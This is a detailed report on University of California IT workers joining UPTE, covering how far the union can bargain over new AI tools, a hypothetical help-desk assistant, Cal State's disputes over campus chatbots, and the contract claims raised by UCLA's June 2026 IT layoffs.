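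UC has shown several times that a public employer can still resist, most clearly in the systems administrators' case, in which PERB's 2019 decision called UC's refusal to bargain "serious and persistent". UPTE has since accused UC of denying the 2025 raises to employees in newly added titles. UPTE's petition gives only the union's side, but the accusation seems to conflict with UPTE's promise on another page that joining brings "immediate access to a strong contract". The state government has faced similar complaints, including a charge SEIU Local 1000 filed on July 22, 2026, accusing it of refusing to bargain fairly over pay, benefits and working conditions.

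Two other groups at UC help separate the advantage of having a public employer from the advantage of joining an existing contract. Teamsters Local 2010's *AHRAs/HRAs/HRGs* reports that on April 28, 2026, PERB put more than 850 human resources employees into a unit that already had a contract. The IT workers took the same route. The communications and marketing staff who voted to join the United Auto Workers in March had no existing contract to join, but the Daily Bruin's *1,600 communication workers ratify contract to join UC’s largest union* (2026) reports that they ratified a contract on September 24.

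The communications staff went from a vote to a contract in a little over six months, about as fast as the research professionals who had joined the same union in 2025. Having a public employer that was used to bargaining and a large union already on campus may have mattered more to the speed than UPTE's existing contract.

### Tech organizing elsewhere in 2026

Tech workers elsewhere also organized in 2026, but the best-known examples show little sign of UC's influence.

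Staff at the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, voted to unionize before UC's workers announced their campaign. Merchant's article of May 22 already mentions the vote, so the UC announcement cannot have prompted it. British law governs their union, so it does not belong in a ranking of American unions.

The National Labor Relations Board's *Wikimedia Foundation, Inc* lists a representation case involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. Because the foundation is a private employer, its staff would have to go through the federal process. If they win representation, they will have to negotiate a first contract, since they have no existing agreement like UPTE's to join.

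Joshua Carroll, the Google product manager in KQED's October 11 article, joined the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of activists that campaigns for better working conditions and a say in how companies use their technology, but does not negotiate contracts. Carroll was concerned about what a company's products are used for. A union contract is less suited to changing that than to winning pay and job security, the main aims at UC.

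UC's example is more relevant to other public employers. UPTE counts 480,000 "computer and mathematical" workers in public institutions, including 200,000 IT workers at public universities, but gives no source for either number. "Computer and mathematical" is a category in federal job statistics that also includes statisticians and actuaries, so not all 480,000 are IT staff. Some already have a union, like the state employees in SEIU Local 1000.

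The 2,100 workers in the petition are about 1% of the total that UPTE estimates for public universities. State law largely determines how many of the others could follow them, because each state sets its own rules for public employees. California allows a union to add job titles to an existing contract based on signatures. In North Carolina, a programmer at a public university can join a union, but state law voids any collective bargaining contract between the union and the university.

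## What the right to bargain over AI allows

UPTE's right to bargain over AI almost certainly comes from state law rather than its contract. HEERA requires UC to negotiate over working conditions, including when a new AI tool changes them. The union can demand talks about a tool's effects on workloads, monitoring, training or layoffs. It probably cannot veto the tool, and its contract may restrict the union further until 2028.

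### The contract

Merchant reported on May 22 that UPTE's existing contract "includes the right to collectively bargain over the introduction of new AI tools". The union's own wording is vaguer. Its recruiting page mentions AI only once, in a passage the union added after the petition, which lists "the ability to bargain over working conditions including AI" among the benefits of the contract. Every union that represents employees at UC can bargain over working conditions, so the passage does not by itself show that the contract has a term on AI.

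The available descriptions of the contract do not support Merchant's account. UPTE's summary of what it won for 2025–2028 covers details as small as the length of orientation meetings, but doesn't mention AI or other new technology. The University of California has relabeled its list of the research unit's articles for the new contract, and none of the 47 titles concerns technology. No article title in the technical unit's previous contract did either. An article whose title doesn't mention technology could still include a sentence about AI, but UPTE would have had good reason to publicize it.

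In its opening proposals of May 2024 for the technical unit, UPTE mentioned AI once, in the article on new and modified job classifications. It wanted the definition of reclassification to include "replacing a substantial portion of a unit position" and replacement by a machine or AI. UPTE apparently wanted to treat a job lost to software like one that UC moves out of the unit by changing its title.

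*Article 19 Management Rights* also favors UC. The version in the 2019–2024 contract lists decisions over which UC "is not obligated to bargain" while the contract is in force. They include introducing "new or improved methods, programs, equipment, or facilities", assigning work, and setting the size of the workforce and standards of performance. UC may choose to consult UPTE about these decisions, but UPTE can take them to arbitration only if they violate an express term of the contract.

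UPTE did not propose changing Article 19 in 2024, so the current version is probably the same or nearly the same. How much of its right to bargain UPTE has given up depends on whether the article covers only UC's decisions or also their consequences for employees. UC could argue that a right to introduce equipment without bargaining would mean little if it had to negotiate over every result. UPTE seems to have the stronger argument. It could answer that PERB accepts a waiver of bargaining rights only when it is clear and unmistakable, and that Article 19 lists decisions without mentioning their effects.

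The contract also has a waiver article, which may set further conditions. *Article 33 Waiver* (2025), from UC's contract with its academic researchers, requires talks about a change during the contract's term only if the change would have a "significant and consequential impact" on a substantial number of researchers. The subject must also fall within HEERA's scope, and the union must ask to negotiate within 15 days of UC's notice. Under that wording, a union might get no talks about an AI tool that transformed the jobs of three people. UPTE's waiver article may be stricter or looser.

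### Decisions and effects

HEERA governs where the union has not waived its rights. Under that law, UC does not have to bargain over programs that the Regents or state law established. This exclusion may not cover an AI tool, because a campus IT department can usually buy software without asking the Regents. But UC hardly needs the exclusion, because labor law generally leaves the choice of services and equipment to management.

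The California Supreme Court explained the usual division between decisions and their effects in a 2011 case about Richmond firefighters, under the similar law for local governments. A city short of money could decide to lay off firefighters without bargaining, but it had to give the union a chance to bargain over how to carry out the decision, including the number and timing of the layoffs, and over the effects on the workload and safety of those who remained. PERB separates decisions from effects in the same way at universities. UPTE's *Representation Resources*, a guide for members, therefore says only that UC must give notice and let the union bargain "at least the effects" of a change.

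The distinction is harder to apply when software takes over part of someone's job. An employer that transfers work from employees in a bargaining unit to people outside it may have to negotiate over the transfer itself. The California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge* (2025), filed against the California State University (Cal State), extends this principle to work given to "humans or bots outside of the bargaining unit". If PERB adopted that view, UC would have to bargain over the decision to use AI in such cases as well as its consequences.

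Introducing an AI system can reasonably be seen as either buying equipment or transferring work out of the bargaining unit. Employers have always bought equipment that takes over tasks, and nobody thinks of a spreadsheet as a worker outside the unit. But a system that reads a request, diagnoses the fault and fixes it does an analyst's work, and an employer could use it just as it would a contractor. The more of a job an AI system can do without supervision, the more its use resembles a transfer of work.

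### A hypothetical help-desk assistant

Suppose a UC campus has 30 business technical support analysts, whom UPTE already represents. They handle 1,500 requests for help a week. The campus plans to buy an AI assistant that it expects to resolve 600 of them, mostly forgotten passwords and simple software questions. The steps in this invented example follow the rules above.

The campus should first notify UPTE, early enough for talks to make a difference. But analysts might hear of the assistant before the union does, particularly if the campus calls it a pilot. UPTE therefore asks members to report changes quickly. The union has six months to file a charge with PERB after it learns, or should have learned, of a violation, and only 30 days to file a grievance under the contract.

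UPTE would then ask for information such as the vendor's contract and any test results. It would also ask what the assistant records about employees, whether the campus plans to cut staff and how long each kind of request takes. Suppose the 600 easy requests take 15 minutes each and the other 900 take 50 minutes. The analysts then spend 900 hours a week on requests, or 30 hours each. The assistant would remove 40% of the requests but only 150 hours, or 17% of the work. If the campus cut its staff by 40% to match, the remaining 18 analysts would each have almost 42 hours of requests a week.

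UC doesn't always hand over information willingly. The Public Employment Relations Board's *Notice to Employees* (2026), from another dispute with UPTE, orders UC to provide contact details and work locations for everyone in the union's three units, going back to August 2023. UC must also pay UPTE's legal fees and a $10,000 penalty. But California has a special penalty for withholding employees' contact details from a union, so withholding an AI vendor's test results might cost UC less.

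With the information in hand, UPTE would send a demand to bargain that names the effects it wants to discuss:

- **Workload:** how many requests an analyst should handle once only the difficult ones remain, and who corrects the assistant's mistakes.
- **Monitoring:** whether managers may use the assistant's records to rank or discipline analysts. UC would probably cite its right under Article 19 to set standards of performance.
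- **Training:** whether analysts learn to supervise the assistant during paid hours, and whether the new duties justify a higher grade.
- **Layoffs:** how many there would be, when, and whether the campus could avoid them by leaving vacancies unfilled. UC could reply that the contract's layoff article already settles the order of layoffs and the right to open positions.

If the talks fail, either side can declare an impasse, which leads to mediation and fact-finding, as in UPTE's last contract talks. In UC's dispute with AFSCME, the fact-finding report came about seven months after the impasse, according to the University of California (2025). UPTE explains that after fact-finding, UC can impose its terms once it has made a last, best and final offer.

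The campus might not have to wait that long to switch the assistant on. In a 1989 ruling about Compton Community College District, PERB allowed an employer to carry out a decision that belongs to management before it had finished bargaining over the effects. The employer must have a deadline it cannot move, or an important interest that delay would defeat, and it must give adequate notice and negotiate in good faith before and after acting. A campus could plausibly meet that test if its old help-desk system was about to lose technical support, but it would have a weaker case if it only wanted the savings sooner.

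The union would also have less power than in 2025, when it could threaten to strike, because its contract has a no-strike article. UPTE says the article still permits publicity that doesn't disrupt UC's operations.

Suppose, finally, that the campus launched the assistant without telling anyone. UPTE could file a charge with PERB. When an employer skips talks about a decision's effects, PERB usually orders it to hold them, sometimes with limited back pay, but generally leaves the decision itself in place. If the campus had broken a specific term of the contract, such as the right to an open position before a layoff, UPTE could file a grievance instead. UPTE says a grievance can take well over a year to reach an arbitrator, who may need another 60 to 90 days to decide.

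The information systems analysts who might work beside the support analysts would not benefit from this yet. They are among the 2,100 people in the petition, and UC has no duty to bargain with UPTE about their jobs until PERB adds them to the unit.

### Whether a union can stop an AI tool

UPTE could not legally stop the assistant just by objecting. The union might still persuade the campus to drop the assistant, as a union did at Sacramento State, a Cal State campus.

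In October 2024, the campus's chief AI officer, Alexander Sidorkin, presented a chatbot for students in a mental health crisis. The campus linked to it on a student resources page, commenting that "AI is better than nothing, when a counselor isn't available." The next day, Sidorkin announced a second chatbot, which interpreted the faculty's union contract. In January 2025, faculty members were offered customized tutoring bots for their courses. In each case, according to the California Faculty Association, the campus gave the union no notice and withdrew the bot when the union objected.

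By objecting, a union can more easily get an employer to withdraw its own tool than keep people from using another one. Campus leaders ordered all the tutoring bots shut down, including those that faculty members had begun to test. But in the retraction attached to the union's charge, Sidorkin said the same technology was available "on the open market".

Cal State denied wrongdoing and settled the case in March 2026, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Cal State Faculty Seek Protections as Campuses Test AI Tools*. The California Faculty Association's *Protecting our Jobs from AI!* says PERB had ruled in the association's favor and that the administration admitted "we have a right to negotiate the use of AI on campus". The outcome is encouraging for UPTE because HEERA covers both university systems, but the settlement binds only the parties that signed it.

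Cal State did not back down so easily over a much larger project, the AI initiative it launched across its campuses in February 2025. The faculty union filed another charge because management had not negotiated. PERB's hearing began in June 2026, about 16 months after the launch, and was due to continue in July. An administrative law judge would then propose a decision, which either side could appeal. The California Faculty Association's *CFA’s PERB Hearing on Management’s AI Initiative Now Underway* cites press reports that Cal State had meanwhile renewed its contract with OpenAI for $39 million over three years.

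The three chatbots were one official's projects, and the campus lost little by giving them up. A union has much less influence once a university has spent millions on a system and thousands of people use it. Even if PERB rules for the faculty, Cal State will have used the tools throughout the case.

### What other unions have won

A contract can give employees more than HEERA does. Two other unions at UC have negotiated terms on new technology in different ways.

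The nurses' contract of November 2025 gives nurses a central role in "selecting, designing, and validating new technology", according to the Daily Bruin (2025). Davis Vanguard's *UC Workers Secure Higher Wages and Improved Healthcare in New Contract* (2025) describes it as a role in evaluating and implementing technology, including AI. On either description, nurses take part before a tool reaches patients, when it is easier to change or reject. But UC could still listen to their objections and buy the system anyway, unless the contract specifies how to resolve disagreements.

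UAW 4811's *Staff Contract Highlights*, which covers student services, research and other staff, lists two terms on new technology. UC may not use new technology such as AI to replace employees' professional judgment, and it must negotiate the impacts of new technology. The first term limits how UC may use a tool after choosing it. The summary also says staff can take contract violations to a neutral arbitrator, so someone other than UC could decide whether UC had used a tool to replace professional judgment.

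Much would then depend on what counts as professional judgment. Deciding whether a strange login comes from a traveling professor or a thief requires it, but resetting a password requires almost none. A campus could therefore let the assistant handle the 600 routine requests in the example without breaking such a rule, although automating those requests is most likely to eliminate someone's job.

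Faculty at Cal State are asking for a much stricter limit. In June 2026, the California Faculty Association (2026) proposed that only a person could be a course's official instructor and that the university "shall not assign or reassign other Unit 3 [faculty] work to AI". The California State University (2026) responded on July 9 with a counterproposal that reserves its right to introduce, test, change or discontinue AI systems. It offered talks, on request, about the "identifiable, foreseeable impacts" of a decision, and $2.5 million for professional development. In early December the faculty still had no new contract and planned to strike from February 1 (Farzan, 2026).

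A union that can bargain only over "foreseeable" impacts could have trouble reopening negotiations once an AI tool is in use. Workers often discover how a tool affects their jobs months after it arrives, when the vendor updates it or managers find new uses for its records.

Employers can offer even less. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects a union's proposed language on AI and describes the university as free to use the technology "in its sole discretion". The union could raise its concerns in a committee. Harvard is a private university and bargains under federal law.

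The table shows what each approach would mean if it applied to the hypothetical help desk.

| Source of the wording | Main term | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| UC nurses' contract | A central role in selecting and validating technology | Analysts help choose and test it |
| UAW 4811 staff contract | AI may not replace professional judgment; UC negotiates impacts | It answers routine requests, and analysts decide the difficult ones |
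| Cal State faculty union's proposal | No assignment of the unit's work to AI | Probably prohibited |
| Cal State management's proposal | Management decides; impacts are negotiable | It goes ahead, with talks if the union asks |
| Harvard's memo | Sole discretion for the university | It goes ahead, and the union can raise concerns |
| HEERA, which UPTE relies on | Bargaining over effects, unless waived | It probably goes ahead, with talks if UPTE asks |

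UPTE thus seems to have weaker rights over AI than the nurses or UAW-represented staff at the same university, though its May announcement gave AI more prominence than pay. UC was evidently willing to put something about technology in writing when UPTE settled its contract, because it settled with the nurses in the same month.

### AI at UC and who governs it

UC has introduced AI mostly campus by campus. By 2024, UC San Diego had a chatbot called TritonGPT, UC Irvine had ZotGPT and UC San Francisco had Versa. These let staff, and in some cases students, use language models with more control over private data than public chatbots offered. In 2024, UCLA bought access to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. These separate efforts are consistent with Russell's remark in June 2026 that UC had not yet introduced AI systematically.

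UPTE would have only one decision to respond to if the university bought an AI tool for the whole system. When ten campuses and several medical centers each try out tools, they can make dozens of small changes, and the union has to notice each one in time to respond.

In 2021, UC adopted general principles for responsible AI, including transparency, accuracy and accountability. These principles guide the university's own decisions, but they are not contract terms, so a union could not take them to arbitration. More detailed rules were still under discussion in 2026. The faculty senate's systemwide working group on AI circulated a report in January. Barish (2026), chair of the UC Riverside senate, asked faculty committees for policy ideas based on the report and wrote in March to a joint AI council of the senate and the administration.

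Faculty have a formal role in running UC through the senate, and some want to use it to control AI. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) describes the AI rollout as a series of "chaotic technology experiments" that has mainly produced overwork, anxious students and frustrated faculty. It recommends treating AI as a senate matter and letting the faculty who use the tools make decisions about them. IT staff keep the tools running but have no senate, so a union is the most obvious way for them to get a formal say.

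### Do IT workers see risks that consultants miss?

Russell argues that workers should have a say because hasty decisions to cut labor through AI create "a more vulnerable system". Russell told the Daily Bruin that the management consultants who recommend such cuts "don't have the knowledge or expertise we have as workers". AI may raise productivity on paper, but the people who maintain a system know which parts fail, which instructions are out of date and which routine requests are sometimes the first sign of a break-in.

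The Sacramento State case offers some support. Union staff knew the faculty contract well enough to test the chatbot that interpreted it and, according to the union, found that it gave wrong information about employees' rights. The union had an interest in finding errors, since the chatbot competed with the union's own advice, but that interest doesn't change whether the chatbot's answers were wrong.

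Workers may also notice when a measure of productivity is misleading. Suppose AI lets a team of 100 programmers write 2.8 times as much code but release only 1.3 times as much software, because people still have to review and test the code. A consultant who counted only the code would conclude that 36 people could do the team's old work, but keeping up the old number of releases would take 77. A university that cut the team to 36 would lose more than half of the people it needed. The programmers would be well placed to point out the mistake if the university asked them before deciding how many to keep.

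However, asking them takes time, which delays any benefits. In the help desk example, the assistant would save 150 hours of staff time a week. Seven months of mediation and fact-finding would lose about 4,500 of those hours, and staff and students would keep waiting for simple answers. AI products also change so quickly that a panel might report on a version the vendor had already replaced. The comment that AI is better than nothing is a good argument for using the assistant when someone is locked out of an account at midnight, though it was a poor argument for sending a student in crisis to a chatbot.

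Workers also have an interest in keeping their tasks, whether or not software could do them well. UPTE's guide for members warns that once people outside the unit share the unit's work and nobody challenges this in time, the work "may well be lost forever", along with chances of promotion or of avoiding a layoff. This concern gives a union a reason to describe a harmless tool as risky. UC and its consultants have the opposite incentive, because they can count payroll savings right away, while failures may come later and fall on someone else.

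These interests make general warnings from either side hard to trust, but specific ones can be checked. If an analyst says that the assistant gives strangers access to accounts, the campus can test that claim. A role like the nurses' best fits Russell's argument, because it brings in workers' knowledge before the university commits itself, without letting them keep a task simply because it is theirs. A veto would be harder to justify, especially at a university where faculty, nurses and IT staff could all claim one over the same system.

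Bargaining over effects does less to prevent bad choices, since it usually starts after management has made them. It mainly helps decide who is harmed by those choices, for instance whether analysts lose their jobs or move to other work. UPTE would need UC's agreement to get a say in choosing the tools. Unless UC offers that sooner, the union's next real opportunity will be the negotiations to replace the contract that ends in 2028.

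## June 2026: the UCLA layoffs as a test of the contract

On June 30, 2026, less than six weeks after UPTE filed its petition, UCLA laid off 27 people in Digital and Technology Solutions (DTS), its central IT department. UPTE's *Petition & rally to reinstate IT workers and protect student services* gives the exact date, while the Daily Bruin puts the layoffs "around late June".

UPTE's communications director, Ansel Herz, told the newspaper that nine of the 27 were union members, while the union's petition gives the number UPTE represented as 10. Both numbers could be right, because the contract also covers people who never joined. Either way, the other 17 or 18 workers could not rely on the contract, even if they had signed up with UPTE that spring.

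### One IT and the deficit

UCLA told faculty and staff on August 20, 2025 that it would pause faculty hiring and consolidate the IT teams spread across its campus. A few weeks earlier, the federal government had suspended more than half a billion dollars of UCLA's research funding, as the Daily Bruin (2025) reported. When Higher Ed Dive asked whether the consolidation would bring layoffs, UCLA did not immediately answer.

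The project, called One IT, began on September 8, 2025 and is due to finish in October 2029. UCLA has more than 40 separate IT units, 10 data centers and 39 email systems, so there is duplication to remove. In the project's FAQ, UCLA promised "no layoffs, no reapplications" during the first phase, which ran from September 2025 to June 2026. If UPTE's date is right, the layoffs came on the last day of that phase.

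DTS runs One IT, and its staff had little reason to think the promise excluded them. UCLA could answer that the layoffs were budget cuts within DTS, separate from One IT. Avetisyan, the chief information officer, attributed them to the university's priorities and finances. The promise is not part of the union contract, so UPTE probably could not ask an arbitrator to enforce it.

UCLA officials disagreed about the size of the university's deficit. Stephen Agostini, then the chief financial officer, alleged early in 2026 that UCLA faced a $425 million deficit for the 2025–26 fiscal year, partly because of mismanagement by past and current administrators. Four days after the Daily Bruin published the allegations, the chancellor announced that Agostini no longer held the position. University officials objected that the $425 million figure included unapproved spending requests. In March, the interim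 chief financial officer, Reem Hanna-Harwell, projected a $220 million deficit on UCLA's central accounts.

If each of the 27 jobs cost UCLA $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the layoffs would save about $4 million a year, less than 2% of even the lower deficit figure of $220 million. The savings would also come in later years, since the fiscal year ended on June 30. The low percentage suggests that UCLA could have kept the nine or ten represented employees, at about $1.4 million a year, without much effect on the deficit. It does not show that the budget was a pretext, because a university closes a deficit that large through many smaller cuts.

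AI was not a stated reason for the layoffs. Neither Avetisyan's published remarks nor UPTE's petition mentions it. The union's omission is the better evidence that AI did not cause the cuts, because UPTE had made AI central to its May announcement and had good reason to raise it again. UCLA's *One IT* lists AI among the new demands on the university's fragmented systems. UCLA also expects consolidation to make AI and automation easier to adopt. That could affect staffing later, but the deficit and the reorganization are enough to explain the June cuts.

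### What each side says

UCLA has given only a brief public explanation. Avetisyan said DTS had eliminated several open positions and adjusted its structure, and that it planned no more reductions "at this time". According to a DTS employee who kept their job and spoke anonymously to the Daily Bruin, Avetisyan told staff in a last-minute virtual town hall that UCLA had considered several alternatives but found layoffs necessary to cut costs.

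UCLA's general policy is to consider staff reductions only after "other creative solutions". But UPTE says its contract specifically requires UC to offer open positions to qualified employees before laying them off. A department could consider a hiring freeze, cheaper software and shorter hours and still fail to make that offer.

Belasco told the Daily Bruin that UCLA had violated the contract and should quickly rescind the layoffs. In its petition, UPTE alleges that UCLA did not offer employees vacancies for which they met the minimum qualifications, did not properly consider newly created positions, and in some cases ignored seniority. The petition does not identify any of the employees or vacancies, so outsiders cannot check the allegations.

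### What would show a breach

To win, UPTE would have to show that UCLA broke a rule about how to carry out the layoffs. It cannot win by showing that UCLA could have afforded to keep the jobs, because the layoff article lets UC decide whether to lay people off. The University of California's *Article 13 Layoff and Reduction in Time*, an earlier version of the article for UPTE's health care unit, calls the right to decide "non-grievable" and "non-arbitrable".

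| Rule | Facts that would show a breach | Facts that would favor UCLA |
|---|---|---|
| Open positions | UCLA had a vacancy that a laid-off employee was qualified to fill, and did not offer it | UCLA had already closed the vacancy, or the employee turned it down |
| Seniority | UCLA kept a less senior person with the same title in the same layoff unit, without a valid exception | The employee was the only one with that title, or the junior colleague had special skills the department needed |
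| Notice | The job ended sooner than the contract allows, without pay for the missing days | June 30 was the day employees got notice, and their jobs ended later |
| Rehire | UCLA later filled a suitable job with an outsider although a qualified former employee had applied | The employee's rehire rights had expired, or the job was at a higher salary level |

By Avetisyan's account, DTS eliminated vacancies as part of the same changes, so the dispute over open positions may depend on when it did so. If those jobs were still open when UCLA chose whom to lay off, UPTE has a strong case. If UCLA had already closed them, it could argue that it had nothing to offer. UPTE might reply that an employer should not be able to avoid the obligation by eliminating vacancies just before layoffs, but it would need contract language or bargaining history to support this.

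UPTE's short summary of the right also does not say whether UCLA had to look only within DTS or also in the dozens of other IT units on campus. The meaning of "qualified" matters too. In its 2024 proposals, UPTE wanted UC to offer any career position for which an employee was qualified "or can become qualified". Under that wording, a classroom technology specialist might be entitled to a help-desk job after some training. The union's UCLA petition relies on minimum qualifications, a narrower test.

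The right is so new that there is little past practice under UPTE's contract to settle these questions. As late as July 2025, according to UPTE, UC's proposals included no right to vacant positions before a layoff. Russell wrote in *Beating UC's unnecessary layoffs* that UC had already agreed to offer vacancies to workers represented by AFSCME and the nurses' union. An arbitrator could look at how UC applied those promises.

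Seniority is easier to check. *Indefinite Layoff UPTE (5 years or more)*, a 2014 letter template from the UC Office of the President, requires the manager to state why the employee was selected, for example as the only or least senior person with that title in the layoff unit. The union gets a copy. If UCLA still uses a similar letter, UPTE could compare the reason in each letter with a list of the remaining staff and their months of service.

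### Grievance and arbitration

The usual way to settle such a dispute is a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer broke the contract. UPTE would have had 30 days to file one, until about July 30. Management answers first. If the union is not satisfied, it can take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision normally binds both sides.

UC may be able to slow this down. In 2024, UPTE proposed removing a "unilateral right to a separate arbitrability hearing". This right lets one side insist on a hearing about whether the arbitrator has the power to decide the case. The union does not list the removal among its gains. If the right survives, UCLA could argue at such a hearing that UPTE is really challenging the decision to lay people off, which the contract does not allow an arbitrator to review.

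A grievance filed in July 2026 would probably not be decided before late 2027, by UPTE's own estimate of how long cases take. This delay is a serious weakness for recent hires, because their single year of preferential rehire would run out before the arbitrator ruled.

If the union won, an arbitrator would typically order UCLA to offer the employee a job and make up lost pay, minus what the employee earned elsewhere. Suppose UCLA should have offered an analyst a vacancy paying $80,000, and the analyst was out of work for six months, then spent a year in a job paying $68,000. The loss would be $40,000 for the first six months and $12,000 for the year after. If the arbitrator also deducted the analyst's seven weeks of severance, about $10,800, the award would be roughly $41,000. If UCLA had breached the seniority rule, it might have to take back one person and lay off another, which would save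 no jobs overall.

UPTE could also file an unfair practice charge with PERB, and for a layoff on June 30 it would have until about the end of December. But PERB does not enforce contracts as such, so the union would have to allege a violation of HEERA, such as retaliation or a refusal to provide information. UC-AFT filed a charge on August 27, 2026 over the lecturers' layoffs at UC Merced, with more than 500 pages of evidence. *Was Cal's new content studio a union-busting effort?* (Covucci, 2026) reports another charge at UC Berkeley, where 17 athletics department employees were laid off weeks after their union won certification. At UCLA, UPTE has publicly alleged a breach of contract. The timing of the layoffs alone would be weak evidence of retaliation, since most of the people laid off were outside the unit.

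By early December 2026, neither UPTE nor UCLA had announced a grievance, a ruling or any reinstatements. UPTE may have filed a grievance without publicizing it. But the union is quick to report its victories, and the highlights of its August newsletter mention a win for UPTE social workers at UCLA but not the IT staff. The layoffs therefore probably still stood. The One IT project continued. UCLA's *CIO Message* (2026), sent by Avetisyan's office on September 4, described the work of 12 groups that had advised on it.

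### Layoffs that UC reversed

The union has had faster results elsewhere. On March 23, 2026, UC Irvine Health sent layoff notices to dozens of health care workers. UPTE contacted the press, organized a rally and publicly warned of legal action. According to the union, UC Irvine Health withdrew the notices of eight quality improvement specialists within days and apologized for an "oversight". UPTE later recovered two more positions.

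None of these were IT jobs, and no arbitrator ruled on them. The word "oversight" suggests that UC Irvine Health had overlooked a rule, though UPTE does not say which one. The contract may have helped by giving the union a credible legal threat, but bad publicity could have been just as important, since the hospital system was spending billions on expansion.

In 2025, the union could also threaten to strike. After UC San Diego Health announced layoffs that summer, more than 200 members attended an emergency meeting and discussed a walkout. The health system then committed to resolving most of the layoffs of UPTE-represented staff, and the union called off a strike planned for July 22, according to UPTE's *Victory over UCSD Health layoffs, and what’s next*. Under the no-strike article in the new contract, the union could not apply that kind of pressure over the UCLA layoffs.

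In July 2025, UC Irvine laid off John Salinas, the last help-desk technician in its School of Social Ecology, and the union responded with a rally and a petition (UPTE's *A single layoff makes a campus-wide impact*). Seniority could not have helped Salinas if the school was the layoff unit, but under the new right, an offer of a help-desk vacancy elsewhere on campus could have.

Represented IT staff at UCLA had better protection when the university told them to reapply for their jobs, apparently in the reorganization that Belasco recalled. According to UPTE's *UCLA thought they could lay off their IT staff*, the union answered that UCLA could not impose such a change in working conditions on people under the union contract. UC must negotiate a demand that staff reapply, but the contract leaves the decision to cut a job to management.

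### When an open position helps

The right to an open position saves the most jobs when UC is cutting in one place and hiring in another. Suppose a campus plans to lay off ten analysts and has four vacancies they could fill. If it offers them the vacancies, six people lose their jobs instead of ten. This adds little to the campus's spending if it was going to hire four people anyway. But if it needs to save ten salaries, it has a reason to close the vacancies first, and then all ten analysts may lose their jobs.

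UC Irvine Health was expanding when it sent its notices, so it could more easily find other positions for the people it had cut. UCLA had a large deficit and was eliminating open positions. Belasco told the Daily Bruin that thousands of IT employees had joined because the contract "requires alternatives to layoffs", but that protection is weakest in a budget crisis, when employees are most likely to need it.

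One IT could be a larger test of the contract. UCLA plans to decide how each IT unit will change by June 2027, then move people and systems into DTS from July 2027 to October 2029. It has not publicly promised to avoid layoffs in those years. Merging the units could change who is at risk. If UCLA treated the enlarged department as a single layoff unit, seniority would protect a long-serving database administrator who is now the only one in a small school, and a newer colleague elsewhere on campus could be laid off instead. UPTE asked for broader layoff units in 2024, but UC still decides their boundaries.
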